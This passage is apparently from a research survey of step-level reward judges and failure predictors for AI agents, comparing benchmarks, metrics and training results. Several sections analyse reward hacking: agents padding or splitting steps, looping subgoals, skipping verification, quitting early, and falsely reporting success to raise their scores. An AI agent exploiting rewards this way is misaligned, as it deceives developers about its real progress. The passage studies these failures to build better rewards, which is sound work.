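The rule works well for step 3, which looks like routine cleanup but removes the last chance to recover the files. It is harder to apply to step 5. The penalty ends when the agent acknowledges and corrects its mistake, but this mistake can't be corrected. The penalty also ends when a step no longer depends on the false belief and resumes progress on the task. Step 5 no longer depends on the false belief, but it arguably doesn't resume progress.

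If annotators give the honest admission in step 5 a −1, it gets the same label as a false report of success, so training a policy on such labels does not favor honest reports over false ones.

### How far people agree

Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they had given the same label to 89.1% of steps. Two people will often agree by chance if one label is very common, so Fan and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

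$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.767 implies that chance would produce about 53% agreement, so the experts' agreement was roughly three quarters of the way from 53% to 100%.

The experts also had the official solutions and draft labels from three language models, which could have led both of them to the same answer. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the drafts and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the drafts made labelling easier without adding much bias. The final labels differed from each model's drafts on more than a quarter of steps, but the five-point drop in agreement is compatible with some influence from the drafts.

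Annotators can agree on most steps and still disagree about where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), where people looked for the root cause of problems in long agent runs, 185 of 310 pairs of annotations marked different steps, and only 31 of those 185 were within five steps of each other. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for the critical error on τ²-Bench, but it kept only trajectories on which at least two of three annotators had agreed, so this figure leaves out the most disputed cases.

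### Twenty judges

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 language models as judges. Each judge read the complete trajectory and labeled every step. The researchers instructed the judges to label each step using only the information available at that point, but the judges could still use information from later steps.

Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the human one. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge and the human annotators place the first −1 on the same step, or both find no errors. These are some of the results, in percent. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning at length before answering.

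| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

The best step accuracy is close to the 84% that people reached without draft labels, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish stronger judges on this measure. Marking every step +1 would score roughly 63%, based on the published shares of each label, and eight of the eleven open models scored lower.

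Even the stronger judges give +1 too often. They have the most trouble with steps labelled 0, which they usually mistake for +1. Fan and colleagues point out that the usefulness of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses a search result several steps after finding it. Judges also mark down correct steps for breaking rules that don't exist.

Finding the first error is harder than labelling steps, especially in long runs. On the longest quarter of trajectories, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22.

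Small judges have since improved. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained them without step labels. The judge reasons about a run, labels its steps and predicts whether the run succeeded, but gets a reward only if it predicts the outcome correctly. The idea is that reasoning that finds real errors should also predict outcomes better. On AgentProcessBench, this training raised the first-error accuracy of the best judge, which has 4 billion parameters, from 43.7% to 49.1%.

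The same method helped far more in mathematics, raising the same small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on the error-finding test that Zhang and colleagues used to compare sources of labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues attribute the difference to a looser link between steps and outcomes in agent tasks. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if none of the steps it took was wrong.

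### Why weak agents can have good steps

The smallest of the five agents, with 4 billion parameters, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tends to stop early on difficult tasks, before it makes more errors.

Rewarding an agent for its average step label gives it a reason to quit when a task gets difficult. Suppose a weak agent takes two good steps, makes a mistake and gives up, so two thirds of its steps are correct. A stronger agent takes four good steps, makes a mistake and continues for seven more steps that all depend on the mistake. Only a third of its steps are correct, although it got further before going wrong. The rule that carries errors forward widens this gap.

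### Picking the best of eight runs

Fan and colleagues also used the judges to choose among eight runs for each GAIA question. One method takes the first run that the judge marks as successful. Another takes the run with the highest share of steps labeled +1. A third uses the step labels to choose among the runs marked as successful.

| Judge | Outcome verdict | Share of +1 steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
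| Qwen3-30B | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

A majority vote got 49.1%, and a perfect selector would have got 77.4%. Adding step labels to the outcome verdict helped every judge, but the test was small. The percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests there were 53 questions and the gains ranged from one question to eight.

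Fan and colleagues repeated the combined method without the rule that carries errors forward, so the judges labelled each step independently. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking dropped from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini from 58.5% to 52.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. They suggest the rule helps only if a judge can reliably tell which later steps depend on an error. The seven-question drop for DeepSeek with thinking is some evidence for the rule, but the other two changes are too small to mean much.

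### Choosing between two actions

An agent choosing its next action needs a scorer that can compare its options. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 984 pairs of possible next actions. The judge reads the history and the tool descriptions but doesn't see what either action leads to. It has to pick the better of the two, so guessing would score 50%.

For some pairs, a model proposes an action at one step of a reference solution, and that action becomes the wrong option if it differs from the reference. For others, a language model finds the first mistake in a failed run and writes a better action. Three models then check each pair, and people review some of the pairs the models disagree on. Models therefore do most of the labeling, but the labels matched human judgment on 96 of 100 sampled pairs.

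The paper also trains its own scorers from Qwen3-4B, using part of the BFCL and ToolSandbox pairs. ToolPRM-Base learns to output the right choice, and ToolPRM-GRPO learns by reinforcement learning to reason before it chooses. These are the percentages of correct choices on the test pairs:

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
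| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

ToolPRM-GRPO has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL, which was part of its training data. On the other three sets it averages 76%, compared with about 85% for both GPT-5 and Claude. Its training does seem to generalize, since it beats the untrained model by 14 points on GTA and ToolTalk, neither of which it was trained on. ToolPRM-Base got worse on those two sets. Scorers trained for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

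On BFCL, the general models did worse than guessing. In one pair, the user asks the agent to copy files into a backup folder. One action copies them directly by giving their paths. The other first changes the working directory, which is correct because this copy tool only accepts files in the current directory. A judge that relies on how such commands usually work will pick the wrong action. However, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were also two of the three models that checked the pairs, so it is odd that they reject so many of the labels, and faulty labels may partly explain the BFCL results.

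Li and colleagues also used the scorers to pick the best of eight options on GTA and BFCL. Scorers that did well on the pairs improved task performance more, while those below 50% often made the agent worse.

### When errors are rare

A test made of pairs contains one wrong action for every right one. Real runs usually contain far fewer errors, which lowers precision.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test for agents that operate a computer, has labels for 346 important steps, 182 good and 164 bad. It counts a step as good if it raises the chance of success. The annotators looked for good steps that weren't obvious and bad steps that seemed reasonable, and they mostly left out redundant steps because these were hard to identify reliably.

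*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces CUAStepBench, which instead labels every step of 278 runs in 177 applications. Only about 500 of its 5,634 steps are errors. A step counts as an error only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result, so a detour the agent recovers from counts as correct.

Suppose a run of tests contains 5,000 steps, 500 of them errors, and a scorer catches 80% of the errors while wrongly flagging 10% of the good steps:

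| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 errors | 400 | 100 |
| 4,500 good steps | 450 | 4,050 |

Precision is 47%, meaning that more than half of the 850 alarms are false. The imaginary scorer labels 89% of the steps correctly, but a scorer that never flagged anything would get 90%. Wan and colleagues therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the errors alone. The imaginary scorer has an F1 of 59, compared with 0 for the one that flags nothing. On the 346 steps of CUARewardBench, the same error rates would produce about 131 true alarms and 18 false ones, for a precision of 88%.

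Real scorers show the same effect. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on both sets. The method wrongly flagged about 12% of the good steps on CUARewardBench and about 13% on CUAStepBench (calculated from the published scores). Yet 84.1% of the steps it flagged on CUARewardBench were errors, compared with only 30.6% on CUAStepBench. Most of this drop comes from how rare errors are in CUAStepBench, though the method also caught a smaller share of them there.

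These are the results for finding errors on CUAStepBench. CUAJudge is an earlier judge of whole runs, and Wan and colleagues added their own prompt to make it label steps.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 49.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| SeekJudge with two large models | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 |
| Shang and colleagues | 30.6 | 57.2 | 39.9 |

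The methods in the last two rows have similar F1 scores, but in a set of steps with 500 errors, SeekJudge-9B would catch about 165 and raise about 205 false alarms, while the method of Shang and colleagues would catch about 285 and raise about 650. SeekJudge-9B is preferable if every alarm stops the agent, and the other method is preferable if a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

CUAStepBench is harder than everyday use because Wan and colleagues kept runs whose outcome their own system couldn't clearly determine. An independent expert who judged the runs blind got 80.9% of the success verdicts right. The expert didn't label steps, so it is unclear how closely a good step judge could match the human labels.

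### What the judge can see

| Test | Context for the judge | Question |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | Whole trajectory, with an instruction to avoid hindsight | Is each step +1, 0 or −1? |
| ToolPRMBench | History before the action, without its result | Which of two actions is better? |
| CUARewardBench | Trajectory up to the step, or all of it, depending on the prompt | Did this important step help? |
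| CUAStepBench | Whole trajectory | Which steps are errors? |

A high score on one of these tests may therefore be weak evidence of how well a reward model works for another use. ToolPRMBench most closely matches the task of choosing an action before it runs. CUAStepBench suits the analysis of finished runs, since its definition of an error depends on how later steps used the result.

*CUARewardBench* compares the two kinds of context. With the trajectory up to the step, the judge GLM-4.5V recognised 89.0% of the good steps but only 44.5% of the bad ones. With the whole trajectory, it recognised 66.1% of the good steps and 67.7% of the bad ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 67.9% and 66.9% respectively. The later steps may have made the judge stricter, but the two prompts also differ in wording and in what else they require.

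Shang and colleagues varied the context more carefully. Their method groups the actions in a finished run by subgoal, judges each action alongside the others in its group, and then judges what each group contributed to the task. It reached 81.3% accuracy on CUARewardBench, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5 with the better of the benchmark's two prompts. Treating the whole run as one group lowered accuracy to 75.7%, and using fixed windows of five screenshots lowered it to 73.7%. Later steps seem to help most in judging an action when they serve the same subgoal.

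### From agreement to reward

A judge that agreed with people on every step could still produce a bad reward, because the labels record whether a step helped but not how much. If the reward is the sum of the labels, an agent that completes a task in twenty correct steps gets four times the reward of one that needs five. This can encourage unnecessary steps, as with Zhao and colleagues' film-trailer agent, which kept inspecting footage until it ran out of budget.

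Scores from different steps of a run also have to be comparable. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a scorer that predicts from an unfinished run whether a coding agent will succeed, and is meant for comparing runs stopped at the same step. On 500 runs, its average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although each run's final outcome was the same at both steps. Using increases in this score as a reward would therefore reward an agent for taking more steps.

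Finally, human labels cover a fixed set of runs, while a policy in training keeps changing and can find actions that the judge overrates. Accepting a label only if several judges agree can reduce mistakes. On *CUARewardBench*, three judges that had to be unanimous were right about 81.7% of the steps they called good and 85.1% of those they called bad, but they gave a verdict on only about 45% of the steps. The researchers didn't test whether an agent learns better from such labels. Wan and colleagues trained agents with SeekJudge and found no consistent gain from giving each step its own score.

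## Failure predictors for coding agents: do they read the run?

Expert step labels are expensive, but every finished benchmark run has an outcome. A failure predictor learns from these outcomes to estimate the probability that a partial run will fail. One minus that probability is a value score for the latest state. Much of this work is on coding agents, whose failed runs tend to be long and costly. When the predictor flags a likely failure, the system could stop the run, restart it or hand the task to another model.

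The easiest way to train a predictor is to label every prefix of a run with the run's outcome. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models this way to read the last three steps of a run. Every excerpt from a failed run is labeled "abort", even if the agent did nothing wrong in those three steps.

With enough data, the best output for a prefix is the failure rate among runs with similar prefixes. A prefix contains clues to which task the agent is working on, and often to which model is acting. Both affect the failure rate, so a predictor can improve a lot just by recognising hard tasks and weak models.

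### How to reach 0.90 without reading the run

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy world in which half of the software issues are easy and half are hard. An agent solves an easy issue with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1. Chance decides the rest, so the run adds no information about the outcome. Suppose a score is high for hard issues and low for easy ones.

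The AUROC here compares failed runs with successful ones and gives half credit for ties. In this world, 90% of failures are on hard issues and 90% of successes are on easy ones, which gives four kinds of pair:

| | Success on an easy issue | Success on a hard issue |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on a hard issue | 81%, ranked correctly | 9%, tied |
| Failure on an easy issue | 9%, tied | 1%, ranked wrongly |

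The AUROC is $0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.90$. However, two runs on the same issue always tie, so the AUROC within an issue is 0.50.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a real example with the same numbers. An agent attempted two issues from the web framework Django ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. Giving every run its issue's failure rate as a score produces an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. The paper splits this pooled AUROC into two parts:

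$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ is the within-task AUROC, which only compares runs by the same model on the same task. $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over all other pairs, and $w$ is the share of pairs from the same task. In the Django example, $w$ is 18%. With 500 tasks and ten runs of each, it falls to about 0.07%. Ranking the same-task pairs perfectly instead of guessing would then by itself raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003.

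Many benchmarks record only one run per task, which makes $w$ zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that a pooled AUROC from such data, however high, cannot by itself show that a predictor has learned anything about the individual attempt.

### Seven models on 500 issues

Shi and Assunção then looked for the same pattern in real runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Each of seven models attempted every issue once. Of the 3,492 usable runs, 994 failed.

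The predictors output a failure score after 10, 20 or 40 steps, using either the last eight steps or the whole run so far. Most are logistic regressions on word counts, with more weight on rare words. Shi and Assunção also fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. None of the predictors receives the issue text or the model's name, although the run may reveal both.

For comparison, the paper uses scores that ignore what the agent did. "Issue difficulty" is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue. "Model identity" is the acting model's failure rate on the training issues. These are the AUROCs for the 2,840 runs that were still going at step 20:

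| Score | All pairs | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model identity | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Difficulty and identity | 0.929 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.317 |
| Predictor, last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Predictor, full prefix | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

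Issue difficulty, measured from the results of 16 other models, does far better than either predictor on all pairs. The comparison is unfair because nobody has those results for a new issue, but it shows how much of the pooled AUROC can be achieved without looking at the run.

The scores of 0.60 and 0.61 within an issue seem to come from recognising the model rather than judging the run. Each model ran only once per issue, so every pair compares two different models. A predictor that recognised models by their style would do well when the weaker model failed and badly when the stronger one failed, and the predictors show this pattern. A predictor that could tell a good run from a bad one should score above 0.5 in both cases.

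Adding the full-prefix predictor's score to difficulty and identity changed the pooled AUROC by −0.001. In all 18 variants, including the fine-tuned language models, the change was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.02 that Shi and Assunção set in advance. The score also didn't help identify which runs of an issue had failed. This is strong evidence about these predictors, but they are simple, and the runs all come from one benchmark and one agent framework.

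### The last eight steps or the full prefix

At step 20, using the full prefix instead of the last eight steps raises the pooled AUROC by only 0.006. But a scorer that only counts words can't connect an error at step 3 with an edit at step 18, so a more capable scorer might make better use of the earlier steps.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied the window of steps read by a failure predictor, a small language model that also reads the issue. They set the alarm to stop about 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. For the agent Qwen3.6-27B, the predictor caught 41.9% of failing runs with a window of two steps, 44.3% with four, 45.5% with eight and 48.5% with sixteen. At other settings, eight steps did better than sixteen, so there is little evidence that a longer window helps. Adding a summary of the whole run usually made the predictor worse.

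In a more revealing test, the alarm was set to stop 15% of the runs that would have succeeded. The full predictor then caught 58.1% of failing runs. It caught 44.9% without the recent steps, and a rule that only counted steps caught 40.7%. The recent steps help, but these results pool runs from different issues, so the improvement could come from better estimates of how hard each issue is.

### Several runs of the same task

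A direct test needs several runs of each task by the same model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected such data from several sources. These are the results for 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, with a predictor based on features such as message lengths, errors and repeated commands:

| Score | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Predictor after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
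| Predictor after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Predictor after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Task difficulty alone | 0.945 | 0.500 |

A run contains some information about its outcome, and more as it goes on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so short runs dropping out doesn't fully explain the rise.

Failures are harder to predict for stronger agents. On 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder, a much newer model, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through 20 turns. Across 17 models in another data set, it ranged from 0.83 for the weakest to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. That set has only about 60 same-task pairs per model, so the individual figures are rough, but the decline with model strength is statistically significant.

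One possible remedy is to train the predictor only on pairs of a successful and a failed run of the same task, so that recognising the task no longer helps. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model and tested it on 32,406 runs. After 20,000 tokens, the model's within-task AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, although in the full data set the agent had already run a test in 87.5% of the runs still going at that point.

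A simpler predictor's figure rose to 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, when only 23% of runs were still going. Even comparing the finished code change with the official fix gave only 0.62, so runs that look similar can have different outcomes.

These studies are not fully independent. The papers by Shi and Assunção, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, and Srinivasan and colleagues share an author, and the last two both use the Qwen3-Coder runs. But Bulut reached a similar result separately, in mathematics. There, a reconstruction of a published predictor that reads a model's hidden states after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 and a within-problem AUROC of 0.496.

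### Why a difficulty score makes a poor step reward

Most uses of a step-level reward model compare options within one task. If a score depends only on the task, all candidates in best-of-N tie and the choice is random. Such a score also gives GRPO no training signal.

Such a score can't identify a bad action, because it stays the same from step to step. If it also rises with the length of the run, each step gets a similar penalty whether the agent fixed the bug or deleted the tests.

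Even a predictor that did well within tasks would give only a value score, so a mistake many steps earlier could trigger an alarm.

### Why an alarm doesn't show that a retry will help

A run can fail because the issue is hard, because the model is weak, or because this particular attempt went wrong. A retry with the same model mainly helps in the last case. In the toy world, 90% of failures are on hard issues, where a retry works 10% of the time. The other failures are on easy issues, where a retry works 90% of the time. An alarm based on difficulty flags the failures on hard issues and misses those on easy ones. Restarting a flagged run gains nothing, because it had the same 10% chance of success if left alone.

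Agents fail through bad luck often enough to make retries worthwhile in principle. Shi and Assunção analysed repeated runs by two older Llama models on 522 issues. Differences between issues explained 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue explained 42%. Luck may matter less for newer agents. In the four data sets that Srinivasan and colleagues used, differences between tasks explained 71% to 82% of the variation.

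Switching models has a similar problem. The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of the issues, and at least one of the seven solved 86.8%. Some of that ten-point gap would exist even if no model were better suited to particular issues, so choosing the right model for each issue may gain less than ten points. If model A solves every issue with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6, at least one of them succeeds 88% of the time, but running A twice succeeds at least once 91% of the time. A trained router that picked a model from the issue text gained only 0.41 points over the best single model, well within the margin of error. Giving every failed issue to one fixed second model gained 6.91 points, but this assumes a perfect failure detector.

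Wang and colleagues tested actual restarts. With the alarm set to stop 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect and reuse the stopped run's code edits, the rate rose to 71.8%, but this used 43.8% more tokens than running the agent once. The alarms were the same in both cases, so the gain over a fresh start comes from access to the earlier edits.

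Restarts look worse under a fixed budget. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. Restarting at 20,000 tokens leaves 55,000 for the second attempt, which has to explore the code again. In one setting, agents solved 28.7% of the tasks when every run continued and 20.7% when the lower-scoring half of the runs restarted. Across 224 combinations of agent, budget and restart rule, continuing used fewer tokens and solved more tasks in 216, and seven of the other eight were ties.

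### How stopping can still save money

Wang and colleagues saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents by stopping runs when a failure predictor raised an alarm. They set the alarm to stop 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. *AgentStop* (2026) estimates that stopping coding runs at step 5 could cut wasted energy by up to 18–19%, with less than a 5% loss in usefulness.

These results don't contradict the within-task findings, because stopping work on a hopeless issue saves tokens whether or not the agent has made a mistake. Liang and colleagues work out when this pays. Let $g$ be the share of the agent's costs that stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and $r$ the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. The cost per solved issue changes by a factor of

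$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r},$$

so stopping pays only if $g > m + r$. On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, $g$ was about 7% (calculated from the published figures), $m$ was 1.5% and $r$ was 1.0%. The cost per solved issue fell by 4.5%. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, where runs are longer, it fell by 24.2%, but the predictor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. That is a poor bargain for a user who needs those issues solved.

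If the predictor mostly identifies hard tasks, it makes more sense to use that information before the agent starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed runs under a fixed total token budget, giving priority to tasks that another model had solved often and that took few tokens to attempt. With 2 million tokens, one such policy solved 162 tasks, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. The policies used each task's average token use, which a developer usually wouldn't know in advance.

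Recognising task difficulty is less of a drawback when the aim is to estimate an agent's benchmark score with less computation. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains on other agents' runs on the same issues and stops a new agent's run once its outcome seems clear. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut steps by 26%, predicted the outcomes of the stopped runs with 95% accuracy, and changed the agents' measured success rates by 1.1 points on average. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the released system on unseen tasks, its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had acted, while its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps.

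They also simulated predictors of different quality to see when stopping runs would work better than choosing tasks well. On one data set, the within-task AUROC had to reach about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect predictor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million.

A larger judge might get closer to these levels. Liang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the same three-step excerpts as their small predictor. On Claude Sonnet 4.6's SWE-bench Verified runs, Opus had an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.561 for the small predictor. Its checks cost 45% as much as the agent's own work, which raised the cost per solved issue by 35%. Sonnet ran only once per task, so the result doesn't show whether Opus was reading the run or recognising hard issues. None of the within-task tests used a judge of that size.

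## Training agents on step scores: what the policy learns to exploit

A flawed step score does more damage as a training reward than as a failure predictor. A predictor that mistakes a hard task for a bad run stops only that run, but training makes the policy more likely to do whatever raises the score. Choudhury's learned reward, for example, kept rising while the agent's success rate fell. The risk depends on the scorer's accuracy and on how the developer combines the scores of many steps into one reward.

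### A trajectory score plus the average step score

Wan and colleagues built SeekJudge to train agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. Such agents usually learn from a script that checks the computer's final state and returns success or failure. Each application needs its own script, which can stop working after an update or reject a valid solution that its author didn't foresee. SeekJudge replaces the script with a 9-billion-parameter model that summarises each step as text, retrieves individual screenshots when the summaries aren't enough, and rates both the whole run and every step.

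A small statistical model combines the ratings of the whole run into a trajectory score $S^{\text{traj}}$. For the steps, the judge picks one of nine classes, and a fixed table turns the class into a score:

| Score | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| +0.15 | Completes a subgoal |
| +0.10 | Picks the right option where the choice takes some knowledge |
| +0.05 | Undoes an earlier mistake |
| 0 | Routine step on the right path |
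| −0.05 | Detour, ignored warning or pointless repeat |
| −0.15 | Wrong action that does damage, or a false claim of success |

The reward for rollout $i$ with $N_i$ steps is

$$R_i = S_i^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N_i} \sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}.$$

Suppose a run has a trajectory score of 0.80 and five steps. Two steps complete a subgoal and three are routine. The average step score is 0.06, so the reward is 0.92. GRPO compares this reward with the rewards of the other runs and gives every step in the run the same advantage. The step scores therefore affect which runs the policy learns to repeat, but they don't give some steps in a run more credit than others.

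Wan and colleagues average the step scores so that a run doesn't score higher just for being longer. With a sum, an agent could raise its score by repeatedly undoing a subgoal and completing it again, if the judge counted the repeat completions. Each loop would add 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 until the agent ran out of steps. With an average, looping only moves the step term towards the loop's average of 0.05, which would lower the score of the run above.

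Averaging, though, means that routine steps lower the score. In the backup task, copying the reports and deleting the originals each complete a subgoal, while checking the copy is routine. The average is 0.10 with the check and 0.15 without it. After doubling, skipping the check adds 0.10 to the agent's reward, a net gain unless the trajectory score falls by at least as much.

### How SeekJudge compares with other rewards

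Wan and colleagues trained two small open models on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that comes with its own checking scripts. They trained a separate agent for the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are two other model-based judges, which return only a pass or a fail. These are the success rates on new tasks, in percent, averaged over the three areas:

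| Reward in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 22.91 | 30.15 |
| CUAJudge | 24.50 | 25.11 |
| OS-Themis | 22.53 | 25.63 |
| SeekJudge | 27.99 | 31.63 |

Agents trained on SeekJudge's scores beat agents trained on the scripts by 3.3 points on average (standard error 1.15). This is a strong result because the test also used the scripts to measure success. On the training tasks, agents trained on the scripts did best. SeekJudge isn't fully independent of the scripts, since its trajectory-score model was trained on about 1,000 rollouts labelled by them. But one agent trained with a version fitted on other benchmarks still reached 36.5% on Impress, compared with 30.4% for training on the scripts.

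Part of the advantage may come from tasks on which all eight rollouts fail. The scripts then provide no score differences for GRPO to learn from, while SeekJudge can still rank the failures. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so small differences between similar runs count as much as large ones. Suppose four failed runs have the same trajectory score, and the step term is 0.08 in three and 0 in the fourth. The three get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, the same as if three runs had succeeded and one had failed. An error in the step scores therefore does the most harm when the runs are otherwise alike.

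The evidence for the step term is weaker. On Impress, adding it to the trajectory score raised one agent's success rate from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated training runs varied by about 2 points, so the gap is a little less than two standard errors. A pass-or-fail trajectory score gave 35.9%, so a finer trajectory score did not help by itself.

To look for reward hacking, Wan and colleagues scored the same training rollouts of Qwen3-VL-8B with both the judge and the scripts. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to CUAJudge but only 5.1 according to the scripts. For SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. Script errors may explain some of these gaps. When a person blindly rechecked 71 runs on which the scripts and another model-based judge had disagreed, they agreed with the judge on 48.

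### Giving each step its own credit

Wan and colleagues also tried adding each step's own score to its reward. The effect on success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points across the six combinations of model and area. Both extremes came from the operating-system area, which had only 12 test tasks. Average success fell by 3.4 points for UI-TARS and hardly changed for Qwen3-VL.

Shang and colleagues had more success with scores for single steps. Their judge, which groups a run's actions by subgoal, gives each action a score between 0 and 1 for its part in the subgoal, and gives each subgoal a score for its part in the task. The reward for a step is the product of the two:

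$$r_t = r_t^{\text{action}} \times r_t^{\text{subgoal}}.$$

If an agent fills in a form efficiently but the form has little to do with the task, the action might score 0.8 and the subgoal 0.2. Their product is 0.16 and their average is 0.50. On CUARewardBench, the judge recognised 73.9% of bad steps using the product, but only 53.5% using an equally weighted sum.

For training, Shang and colleagues keep the outcome reward from OSWorld's scripts and add a term for each step:

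$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The mean and standard deviation cover every step of all eight rollouts on the task. In a successful run with an outcome advantage of +1, a step that scores one standard deviation above the mean gets +1.5, while a step that scores two standard deviations below it gets 0 and so earns no credit for the success.

These are the results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc, as averages of three runs:

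| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 30.4 |
| Outcome reward and SeekJudge's step scores | 31.4 |
| Outcome reward and adaptive groups | 34.5 |

SeekJudge's scores added only one point here, which fits the mixed results that Wan and colleagues got when they scored steps separately. The better result with adaptive groups suggests that per-step credit helps only if the judge is good enough. The evidence is limited to one small model.

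### More steps, split steps and merged steps

A policy can also raise its reward by changing the number of steps, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose a run has four correct steps and one wrong one:

| Reward for the steps | Original run | Change by the policy | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps minus wrong steps | 4 − 1 = 3 | Adds five harmless steps | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Share of correct steps | 4/5 = 0.80 | Splits each correct step in two | 8/9 = 0.89 |
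| Penalty of 0.05 per step | −0.25 | Puts all the actions in one script | −0.05 |

None of these changes brings the agent closer to finishing the task. Adding an outcome reward doesn't always prevent them. If success earns 1 and each step judged correct earns 0.1, an agent that succeeds in five steps gets 1.5, while one that takes twenty harmless steps and then fails gets 2.0.

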